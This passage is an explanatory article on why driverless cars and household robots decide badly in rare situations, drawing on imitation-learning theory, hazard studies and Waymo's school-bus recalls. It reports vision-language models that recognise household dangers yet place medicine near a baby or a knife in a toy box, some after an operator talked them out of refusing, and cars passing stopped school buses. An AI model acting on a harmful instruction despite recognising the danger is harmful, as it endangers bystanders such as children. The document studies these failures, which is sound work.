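# Why AI systems decide badly in uncommon situations, from driverless cars to household and workplace robots

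## What counts as an uncommon situation, and how a machine decides

Driverless cars and household robots learn most of what they do from recorded examples. Engineers call machine-learned systems that act physically "embodied AI". These systems tend to do well in situations that appeared often in their examples, but they can fail in uncommon situations. Here, "uncommon" means rare or absent in the examples a system learned from, whether or not people would find the situation strange.

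Driverless cars have a much longer record than robots that tidy kitchens in unfamiliar homes. Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

### One decision in a car

A car's decision begins with its sensors. Lidar measures distances with laser light to capture the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras pick up street signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed, even in rain, fog and dust. Waymo adds a detailed stored map of the street. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains what happens to these readings, using the example of a burning vehicle in the road ahead.

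In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire but the lane past it is clear, and the right decision is to take another route or turn around. A fast component combines sensor readings over time into a list of objects and their properties, which here would include the vehicle and the clear lane. A slower component, a vision-language model (a network trained on pictures and text together), works from the camera images and can signal that the vehicle is burning. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car. Separate software checks each path against physical limits and traffic law.

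The vision-language model is too slow to steer by itself. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, explained in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. All this is the company's description of its own design, and Waymo does not report how a car performed at a real fire.

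### One decision at a kitchen table

A robot clearing a table can work with fewer stages. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Physical Intelligence that controls a wheeled robot with two arms and four cameras. When someone asks the robot to put the dishes in the sink, the model takes in the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and first outputs a few words naming the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate". It then uses the subtask and the images to produce a short run of movements, sending target positions for the arms and speeds for the wheels 50 times a second. Black and colleagues added no route planning or collision detection, so the robot lacks the kind of separate check that Waymo's car has. No stage forecasts where the people in the room will go.

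The learned rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does is its *policy*. The policy here is a *vision-language-action model*: camera images and an instruction in words go in, and robot movements come out. Developers usually train such models by *imitation learning*, in which the policy learns to copy recorded human actions. Black and colleagues write the aim as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a,\,o,\,\ell)\sim D}\; \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$$

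where $D$ is the collection of demonstrations, $o$ is what the sensors recorded at some moment, $\ell$ is the instruction and $a$ is the run of movements that followed. Training adjusts the numbers $\theta$ inside the policy $\pi$ until it gives the demonstrated movements as high a probability as it can, averaged over $D$. Consequences appear nowhere in the formula. A movement counts as good because a demonstrator made it, and a situation missing from $D$ adds nothing to the average.

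The two steps at the table have a formula too:

$$\pi_\theta(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)$$

Here $\hat\ell$ is the subtask. The first factor, which produces the movements, depends on $\hat\ell$ but not on the original request $\ell$. If the model chooses a bad subtask, the part that moves the arms can use only that subtask and the camera images.

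### Rare for whom?

The *training distribution* is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. A situation unlike those in the training data is *out-of-distribution*. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, pictures the data as clusters of points, one for dry roads and one for wet. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between the two clusters, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road lies far outside both, and the system has no basis for a response.

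Some situations belong to the conditions that the data should represent but are too rare to have turned up in it. Koopman compares this to a sample of a million lottery tickets, which will probably contain no grand prize. Driving has a *long tail* of such situations, with very many kinds that are each rare but together come up regularly. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) searched driving logs for long-tail scenarios. An automatic search picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the data, and human reviewers threw out most of that, which left 0.03%. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week would drive about 300 of them in long-tail scenarios.

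The self-driving industry calls an uncommon situation an *edge case*, but people disagree about what the term covers. An analyst at S&P Global Mobility told Tech Brew that edge cases are "generally odd or unique examples". The same article excludes robotaxis' trouble with school buses from edge cases because school buses are relatively common. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, wrote to developers that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and told them to fix how their cars behave at such scenes.

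For machines that act physically, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) defines an edge case as "something insufficiently addressed in training", however rare or common people think it is. A heavy parka in summer can be an edge case, and so can a high-visibility vest if the cars that gathered the data avoided roadworks. Even a school bus, an everyday sight, may be one. Under this definition, calling something an edge case does not excuse anyone for a machine's failure to handle it.

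Koopman takes the idea a little too far, though, when he argues that a driverless car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case, unless some equipment was defective. In that case, saying that a car failed because it met an edge case explains nothing, since the failure is the only evidence that its training included too few similar situations. The definition needs a measure of training coverage that can be taken before the car fails.

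Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, offer one. ("Corner case" is a near-synonym.) A new sensor reading $x$ with its correct label $y$ is a corner case if and only if

$$P_{D}(x, y) \approx 0$$

that is, if its probability under the training data is close to zero. Once developers add such readings to the training data, they stop being corner cases. A pedestrian jumping out from behind a parked car can be well covered and still dangerous, so an accident there need not involve a corner case at all. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that one earlier classification lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although some BMW and Daimler systems operate only in traffic jams.

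*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) ranks kinds of driving simply by how often they occur in nuScenes, a widely used dataset, and treats whatever falls outside the most frequent 80% as long tail. This makes some ordinary driving count as uncommon, including overtaking, changing lanes, and driving at night, since 88% of the scenarios take place by day.

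### Objects, attributes, combinations, contexts

The simplest kind of uncommon situation is a new object. Koopman's examples include an elephant on a city street and a stop sign for crossing fighter jets, a kind of sign he has seen at naval air stations. A new object doesn't always cause failure. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a newer robot model that the company asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a long search through the training data, the company found only two similar episodes of its own, both of robots closing an air fryer, and some footage from a public dataset. The robot did part of the task when simply asked, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

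A familiar object can also have an attribute that is new for that object. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, although neither pedestrians nor yellow were new to it. This was apparently because its data included no rain or roadworks, where people often wear yellow.

Combinations of ordinary things are harder to list in advance. Koopman once came upon a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin to see. Driving between the person and the dog would have caught the leash and dragged the dog, possibly with its owner.

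In the last kind of uncommon situation, the context changes the right action. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) gives early simulated examples: a stop sign pictured on a billboard, and a truck carrying a traffic light. Ordinary streets have many others. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks considers a vehicle blocking a narrow one-way street in his neighbourhood. The car behind always detects a stopped vehicle, but the right action depends on why it has stopped. If it is a ride-hailing car waiting for a passenger, a soft toot of the horn often works. If someone is helping a frail person out of the car, any toot is rude. If it is a garbage truck, which will stop again every few yards, the best plan is to take the first side street.

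In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) label each pairing of a scene and an action as normal or anomalous, so a strange scene doesn't count as a failure if the car does the right thing in it. They wrote 112 scenarios, 42 of them from documented incidents, and gave each a right action and a wrong one. For example, a car should hold its speed when it passes a video advertisement that shows glowing brake lights, and it should stop for a charged fire hose across its lane, which it might mistake for flat debris.

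### The stop sign and the pill bottle

Koopman's main example uses three things that any decent training set contains: a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign.

| Where the stop sign is | Right action |
|---|---|
| On a fixed pole, with a pedestrian resting a hand on it | Stop, let the pedestrian cross, then go |
| On a loose pole in a road worker's hand | Stop, and stay stopped until the worker flips the sign to "slow" |
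| On a school bus, swung out | Stay stopped |
| On a school bus, folded back | Disregard the sign |

Even if a detector finds every one of these signs, the car can still do the wrong thing in three cases out of four by applying the rule for ordinary junctions, which is to stop briefly and then go. The only difference between the first two rows may be whether the foot of the pole is fixed in the ground. High-visibility clothing or visible roadworks can also help to tell them apart, but the roadworks may be around a corner.

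Suppose a household robot picks things up off the floor and puts them on the coffee table. It would grasp a pill bottle in much the same way in any home, but what it should do with the bottle depends on the circumstances. If one adult lives alone, a closed bottle can go on the table with the keys and magazines. If a toddler lives there, the table is within reach, so the robot should put the bottle somewhere high or hand it to an adult. If the bottle is open and tablets lie around it, the robot should tell an adult at once, because the child may have swallowed some. And if someone with stiff joints keeps the bottle beside an armchair on purpose, a high cupboard is the wrong place for it.

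The toddler's case would seem ordinary to any parent. *Unintentional Pediatric Poisoning Injuries and Fatalities* (2025), from the US product-safety regulator CPSC, covers this hazard, and Congress passed a law on child-resistant packaging in 1970. Yet a robot's training demonstrations could include thousands of bottles, floors and tables but no case in which the operator changed course because of a child.

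### Seeing, understanding and choosing

A machine can go wrong with the pill bottle in three ways. It may fail to recognize the bottle, because it is half under the sofa or the vision system labels it a toy. It may identify both the bottle and the child without detecting the danger to the child. Or some part of its system may detect the danger, but the machine still puts the bottle on the coffee table. Better cameras help it recognize the bottle but do little to stop it from putting the bottle in a dangerous place once it has detected the danger.

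In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that recognize a danger also act on it. They put twelve vision-language models in control of a simulated robot arm, in 91 household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm. They also asked each model whether following the same instructions in the same scenes would be risky. Ten of the twelve said yes more than 87% of the time, but only two declined because of the danger in more than 70% of episodes when controlling the arm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna called 95.6% of the instructions risky but caused harm in 63.4% of its episodes. The simulator has no fire or poison, so "harm" means that the dangerous arrangement came about, such as medicine within a baby's reach.

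Poisoning scenes, the closest match to the pill bottle, went worst. The models caused harm in 61.1% of them and mentioned the hazard in only 7.8%. Across all harmful episodes, Chang and colleagues sorted the causes by the short comments the models wrote after acting:

| Cause of the harm | Share of harmful episodes |
|---|---|
| Never mentioned the victim or the hazard | 48.7% |
| Mentioned them correctly but showed no sign of seeing a danger | 26.2% |
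| Noted a danger and went ahead | 16.3% |
| Got the victim or the hazard wrong | 8.7% |

Plain misperception is the smallest group of failures. The largest group, in which the model never mentions the baby, is harder to classify. The model may have missed the baby, but most of these models recognised the risk when someone asked. They had the knowledge but didn't act on it, which looks more like a problem with choosing than with seeing. The boundary with failures of understanding is also unclear. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby". Chang and colleagues count this as noting a danger and going ahead, though the model was guarding against a collision.

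In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) found a more open contradiction between words and actions. In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model flagged the hazard before it acted. In one task, the model is told to move a knife off a cutting board when the only free surface is a child's toy box. Six models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 episodes when they gave a single answer or plan, and in 69 of 120 when they controlled the robot step by step. Those counts include episodes in which a scripted operator talked the model out of a refusal. Across all eleven tasks, the rise in unsafe behavior from chat to robot control came from the three models with openly published weights. The three closed models showed no measurable increase.

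Vision-language-action models learn by copying demonstrations of tasks, and Chang and colleagues observe that nothing in this training teaches them to decline a command they can carry out. The released version of π0.5 caused harm in only 19.0% of the hazardous episodes, largely because it failed at most of the tasks. After further training on demonstrations that contained no hazards, it became more capable and caused harm in 34.6%.

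## Why training on common cases leaves rare ones unlearned

Training adjusts a policy to lower its average error over the training data. To see what this does to rare cases, sort the situations in the data into kinds. Let $p_k$ be the share of situations that belong to kind $k$, and let $L_k(\theta)$ be the policy's average error on that kind. Training looks for the numbers $\theta$ that make

$$L(\theta) = \sum_k p_k \, L_k(\theta)$$

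as small as possible. The imitation-learning formula given earlier has this form. A kind that makes up one situation in a million gets a weight of one in a million, however bad a mistake there would be.

Suppose that 99% of situations are common and 1% are rare, and that training has to settle on one of two policies:

| | Error on common cases | Error on rare cases | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
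| Policy A | 1% | 10% | 1.09% |
| Policy B | 0% | 100% | 1.00% |

Policy B fails in every rare case but still has the lower average error, because its small gain on the common cases outweighs those failures. Large networks can often fit both groups, so training may not require choosing between them. Developers can also give the rare cases more weight, if they can identify them and have examples. But a system can still fail in every rare case while having a low average error and scoring well on a test set with the same mix of situations.

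In *VILTA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three driving policies in three simulated towns, first in normal traffic and then with a nearby car making hazardous moves such as cutting in. Average crash rates were between 21% and 29% in normal traffic and between 34% and 57% with the hazardous car. Rarity may explain part of the increase, but it can't explain all of it, because a car that cuts in is hard to avoid even with practice, and two of the three policies had practised against hostile traffic.

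### Kinds that the data never contain

Weighting makes no difference to a kind of situation that is missing from the data altogether. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of rare situation, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. Together they make up 1% of all situations. The chance that a particular kind never turns up in $n$ independent training situations is

$$(1 - 10^{-7})^n \approx e^{-n/10^7}$$

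After a million training situations, about 90% ($e^{-0.1}$) of the rare kinds are still unseen, so about 0.9% of future situations will be of an unseen kind. With ten times as much data, about 37% of the rare kinds are still unseen, and they make up about 0.37% of future situations.

A hundred times as much data would clear up nearly all of them, but only because every kind in the example is equally rare. A second example spreads the same 1% over five groups of kinds, with 0.2% in each. Each kind in the first group has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the kinds in each successive group are ten times rarer, down to 1 in a billion. This tail is heavier, meaning more of its probability lies in extremely rare kinds.

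| Training situations | Future situations of an unseen kind, all kinds equally rare | The same, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.90% | 0.65% |
| 10 million | 0.37% | 0.45% |
| 100 million | less than 0.0001% | 0.25% |
| 1 billion | practically none | 0.07% |

With the heavier tail, ten times as much data mostly resolves one group of situations and barely helps with the rarer groups. A developer with data on a million situations would consider the heavier tail the milder problem, but at a hundred million it is thousands of times worse than the lighter one.

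Nobody knows these probabilities in advance for real roads or homes. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gets around this by counting $N_1$, the number of kinds that turned up exactly once:

$$P(\text{the next situation is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

A kind of situation that turned up only once could easily have been missed, so a large number of such kinds suggests that many others were missed. In the first example, about 9,050 kinds would turn up exactly once in a million situations, and dividing 9,050 by a million gives the correct answer of 0.9%.

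Unlike Koopman's definition of an edge case, this gives developers a measure of coverage that they can take before a car fails. But someone has to decide what counts as one kind of situation, such as whether a damp road is separate from a wet one. The estimate also assumes that future situations will come from the same mix as the training data, which stops being true when a fleet moves to a new city.

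### The heavy-tail ceiling

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, put the problem in terms of miles. He imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. Its developer tests it for a billion miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world, and fixes every surprise that turns up. (Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are a fifth of that.)

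Suppose two driverless cars start with the same safety record, each meeting a surprise about once every million miles, and each is tested for a billion miles. If the first car's surprises are of 100 equally common kinds, each kind comes up once every 100 million miles. The car meets each kind about ten times during the test, and with luck the developer fixes them all. If the second car's surprises are of 100,000 kinds, each comes up once every 100 billion miles. That car meets only about 1% of them during the test, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

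Koopman calls this limit the heavy-tail ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concludes that simply driving a car, finding failures and fixing them might never make it acceptably safe, and that cars will also need a way to detect surprises.

Whether real driving has such a heavy tail is still an open question. One of Koopman's slides has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and in his recent essay on edge cases he still writes only that the tail "might be" too heavy. The arithmetic is also optimistic because it assumes that every fix works. Koopman points out that retraining on a known edge case sometimes fails. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which machine learning handles everything from sensor readings to driving, because it can be hard to work out which training data would change a bad behavior.

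### A weak signal from the rare cases that do turn up

A network may learn little from a rare case even when the training data includes it. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) attributes this problem to the way networks learn.

At each step of training, the network processes a batch of examples. Each example yields a gradient, which is a list of how the error on that example would change with each of the numbers $\theta$. The training software averages the gradients over the batch and uses the result to adjust $\theta$. If one situation in a million is safety-critical, most batches contain none. When one appears, the software averages its gradient with many others that have little to do with safety.

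Liu and Feng compare two ways of averaging. One counts every example in the batch, and the other counts only the safety-critical examples and sets the rest to zero. If the share of safety-critical situations is $\rho$, then under certain conditions

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the average, or how much it jumps around from batch to batch. Both averages are right in the long run. But if one situation in a million is critical, the ordinary average has at least a million times the variance, and it would take at least a million times as many examples to make it equally steady.

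Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing "exponentially" with rarity, but they measure rarity by $-\log_{10}\rho$, which is 6 for a one-in-a-million event. So halving the frequency of critical events only doubles the ratio.

The theorem has two conditions. The gradients from ordinary situations must average to zero, and they must typically be as large as those from critical situations. Liu and Feng argue that the second condition holds best at the start of training, when the network's weights are still random. Later, a network that handles ordinary driving well should get only small corrections from it, so the noise should shrink. Their example for the first condition is a model that controls the other cars in a safety test and learns to create dangerous encounters. Such a model learns nothing from ordinary driving. Because a driverless car does learn a good deal from it, the theorem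 describes only how the car learns the safety-critical part of its job.

According to Liu and Feng, common cases can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one in driving data, while the usual methods of rebalancing data work for ratios of up to about a thousand to one. The problem also gets harder as cars improve, because a safer car has fewer dangerous encounters to learn from.

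In an earlier version of the article, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng explain that a network needs examples of near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn from the times when the car got out of trouble. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly uneventful driving from before the danger began.

The shape of the tail in the distribution of dangerous events matters a great deal for cases missing from the data, as the table of unseen kinds shows. Liu and Feng say that it isn't essential whether the distribution has a long tail, since rarity causes the trouble, and they are right about cases already in the data.

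### One slip leads to another

A policy that copies demonstrations can also create its own uncommon situations. Careful drivers keep near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. If the policy steers slightly wrong, it ends up in a position that is rare in the recordings, where it is more likely to go wrong again.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how far such errors can compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

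$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a task with $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The demonstrator's policy is $\pi^*$ and the learned policy is $\pi$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the learned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over situations the *demonstrator* gets into.

$T$ is squared because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and after that mistake it may be somewhere unfamiliar and get all the remaining steps wrong, up to $T$ of them. Each chance has a probability of around $\varepsilon$, so the product is $T^2\varepsilon$.

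A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 steps, it would make 0.1 errors on average in that time if no error led to others, but the bound allows for up to 100 if errors do lead to more errors.

This is a worst case, although Ross and colleagues cite problems that come close to it. They also prove that the gap between the learned policy's performance and the demonstrator's grows only in proportion to $T$ if the demonstrator can recover from any slip within a few steps and the learned policy rarely errs in the situations it gets itself into. To meet the second condition, they proposed DAgger, a method in which the learned policy acts, an expert gives the right action for each point, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to the data. In a real car, this means letting an imperfect policy drive into dangerous situations,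 or at least close to them.

Later work has made the picture both better and worse. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that growth with the square of task length is not inevitable even without an expert on call. It becomes linear if the following hold:

- training maximizes the log-probability of the demonstrated actions, as in the formula for imitation learning given earlier;
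- the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation;
- a single policy serves for every step;
- the network is able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly.

If the total penalty over a task is also capped, however long the task is, the bound on error no longer depends on task length. Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game and found that errors were no larger on longer tasks. But human demonstrators don't always act the same way in the same situation, and in the worst case their variation can make error grow with the square of task length again.

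Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that such results do not suit robots. A policy can copy a chess move exactly but can only approximate a joint angle. They prove that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where small disturbances die away on their own. In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems and has too little data to tell which one it is in. Copying the demonstrator closely enough to do well on the training data will destabilize one of them.

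The proof applies to policies that respond smoothly to their inputs and involve no randomness, or only a simple kind. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from recordings can avoid it in general. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites these proofs as a reason to change the policy's output and how people collect the data, since changing the learning procedure alone won't help.

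Most current robot policies output several actions at a time, which roboticists call action chunking. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that chunking raised success on one set of simulated tasks from 19.8% to 88.7%. A policy that chose one action at a time, but from a slightly old observation, did almost as well, at 86.8%. Part of their explanation is that an older observation predates the robot's latest errors, so it looks more like the training data.

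Compounding error explains only part of the difference. In one task, the demonstrators paused when the gripper reached a drawer handle. A policy that uses only the current image has no record of how long it has waited, so it can't reproduce the pause. It went off course there and ended up in situations unlike the demonstrations. The worst-case bounds also allow far more failure than the robots showed, since policies without chunking still succeeded 68.9% of the time on a different set of 90 tasks. The theory shows how errors can grow but doesn't predict how often a given robot will fail.

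Chunking delays a robot's response to events it didn't cause. If a child reaches for the pill bottle just after the robot starts a chunk, the robot won't respond to the child until the policy makes its next prediction.

### Cues that usually work

Most of the stop signs a car passes are at ordinary junctions, so a network that learns to stop briefly and then go at every stop sign will be right in nearly all its training examples. But the sign alone doesn't determine the right action, because a car must stay stopped while a road worker holds one up or a school bus has one extended.

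The average-error formula explains why training leaves such rules in place. If a cue gives the right answer in 99.9% of examples, relying on it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, so training has little left to correct. The cue will also be 99.9% accurate on a test set with the same mix of examples. More data of the same kind will not help, and may even strengthen the network's reliance on the cue. The network needs examples in which the cue gives the wrong answer.

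The early perception system that had trouble with people in yellow clothing may have learned a cue of this kind. Koopman suggests that such a system could treat anything yellow as a road sign. He also asks what a car would do about a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. His 2018 slides show an example of a detector that missed a person standing next to a light pole, which suggests that the background affected its detections.

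These examples are suggestive but don't prove much. To show that the system missed people in yellow clothing because of the color, Koopman's team would have needed to change only the clothing's color in the images and check whether the system then detected the people.

### Confidence far from the data

Unfamiliar situations would be less dangerous if a network's confidence always dropped in them. The average-error formula doesn't ensure this, because it covers only situations in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of a common type of network can instead rise on inputs far from its training data.

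A network that sorts images into classes computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and turns the scores into confidences:

$$\text{confidence in class } k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

ReLU networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. This divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region, each class's score changes linearly with the input. Moving an input far enough in almost any direction takes it into a region that extends forever. From then on, the scores change at different steady rates, so the gap between the highest score and the rest keeps growing. The network's confidence in the highest-scoring class approaches 100%, even though the input is nothing like the training data.

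Real images can't go infinitely far out, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. So Hein and colleagues also measured the average confidence of trained networks on images that belonged to none of their classes:

| Trained on | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of ten kinds of object | 94.9% | 80.0% (house numbers) | 82.5% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 73.2% (photos) | 72.0% |
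| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 82.1% (handwritten letters) | 46.3% |

Each network had ten classes, so its confidence should have been about 10% when it had no basis for choosing among them. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, but not by enough to be a reliable warning. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photos also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers.

Extra training on noise lowered the photo network's confidence on noise to 10%, but its confidence on photos of unfamiliar kinds of object stayed at 76.4%. This matters because many uncommon situations on roads and in homes are new combinations of ordinary things, so they resemble those photos more than the noise.

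These were small networks by today's standards. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, the type of network inside most vision-language models, because their scores don't follow straight lines in the same way. It therefore doesn't prove that every modern policy must be overconfident. But Koopman regards overconfidence on edge cases as an unsolved problem for robotaxis, because a car has to detect that it is in difficulty before it can ask a person for help.

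### Does a machine need to meet every case?

In the unseen-kinds calculation, a situation is new if it is missing from the driving logs or robot demonstrations. But many current policies start from large models already trained on internet text and images, which include burning cars, fire hoses and toddlers with pill bottles. If what these models learned carries over, the machine doesn't need a demonstration of each case.

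*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball that rolls into the street. A system with general knowledge can infer that a child may follow, and slow down before any child is in view. Liu and Feng similarly argue that because people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, it must be possible to drive well without first meeting every rare event.

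Suppose that general knowledge lets a policy handle nine out of ten situations of a kind it never saw in training. In the heavier-tailed example, with a million training situations, the share of situations it can't handle would fall from 0.65% to 0.065%. Reaching 0.065% without that knowledge would take more than a thousand times as much data.

General knowledge may not carry over this well. Yu and colleagues argue that it can help, but their survey doesn't measure how much. The sweet potato and air fryer task is better evidence. The robot's model was very probably pretrained on pictures and text about air fryers, but the robot still needed coaching to do the task well.

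The household-hazard tests by Chang and colleagues are evidence against explaining failures by a lack of knowledge, since most of their models had the general knowledge but often failed to use it when they controlled the robot arm. π0.5's rate of harm rose after further training on hazard-free demonstrations, which one would also expect from the average-error formula. When the later training data contain no hazards, a policy's error on hazards has no weight in the average, whatever the model learned about them beforehand.

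So pretraining helps a lot with kinds of situations missing from the robot's training data, but much less with problems caused by what training rewards. These 2026 results don't show how much a larger model would help, because none of the studies varied model size while keeping the rest of the training fixed. A direct test would take models of several sizes, leave one kind of hazard out of all their robot data, and compare how often each model acts correctly when it meets that hazard.

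## What driverless cars have done in rare conditions

A company that finds a safety defect in its driverless cars must report it to NHTSA as a recall, even if the repair is only a software update to cars the company owns. Unlike crash counts, these reports describe what the software did. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed recalls over how its cars behaved around school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic.

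### Passing the school bus

On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta was letting students off. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its stop arm and the front bar that keeps children from crossing too close to the bumper. A Waymo car with no one at the wheel came out of a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the agency's investigation, the car stopped at first. It then steered right to clear the corner of the bus, turned left across the front of it, near the students, and drove away past the stop arm.

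NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, as they had in Austin. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district to Waymo, counts 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses between the start of the school year and 20 November, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

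Waymo gave its explanation in the recall report it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had detected the buses and had stopped or begun to stop. But Waymo also designs its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. While a car waited, its software could classify it as blocking the bus, and the car would then move off to get out of the way.

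The cars already had features for keeping out of the way, but this behavior began only with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, cars sometimes treated a bus that had stopped to let children off as one they were holding up.

The car detected the school bus and at first made the right decision. But it had no firm priority between two rules that seldom conflict, staying stopped for a school bus and not obstructing one. The fix gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way.

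A shortage of school buses in the training data doesn't explain this failure well, since the earlier software had the same features and did not show the behavior. A shortage may still have contributed. If the new prediction method was trained mainly on buses that were about to pull away, it would tend to predict that a bus at a school stop would do the same. Waymo has not described how it trained the method, so this is a guess. The report does establish that improving one part of a system can lead to a failure in a situation the whole system used to handle.

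### The violations after the repair

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October 2025, and the company installed new software on its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November, it told the Austin district that updates were in place. The district then recorded five more violations, concluded that the updates weren't working, and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

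Those five violations are weaker evidence than the district thought, because some of the cars may not have had the new software yet. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the defect, the last on 14 November, three days before the update reached every car. The company said it believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

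The later violations are harder to explain away. Education Week (2026) reported that Austin had reached 23 violations in January. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, counted at least 24, including at least four since the update. On 19 January, a car drove past an extended stop arm while children waited to cross. On 25 March, another passed a bus that was loading children, according to the Austin radio station Talk1370.

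NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after November 2025, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. The public counts from Austin don't match this, with about 19 violations up to the repair and only a handful in the months after it. NHTSA must have used other records, probably including Waymo's own, but it has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

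The repair may still have helped, even though most of the violations came after it. Cars drove with the defect for about two months before the update, while the period after it lasted most of a year and the fleet was growing. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behavior around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging if true, but a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer is there to record it.

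### The remote assistant who answered "No"

One of the violations after the repair had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but doesn't regulate, used video to reconstruct the violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three human drivers went past the bus in the lane beside it. The school district had asked Waymo not to drive during those hours.

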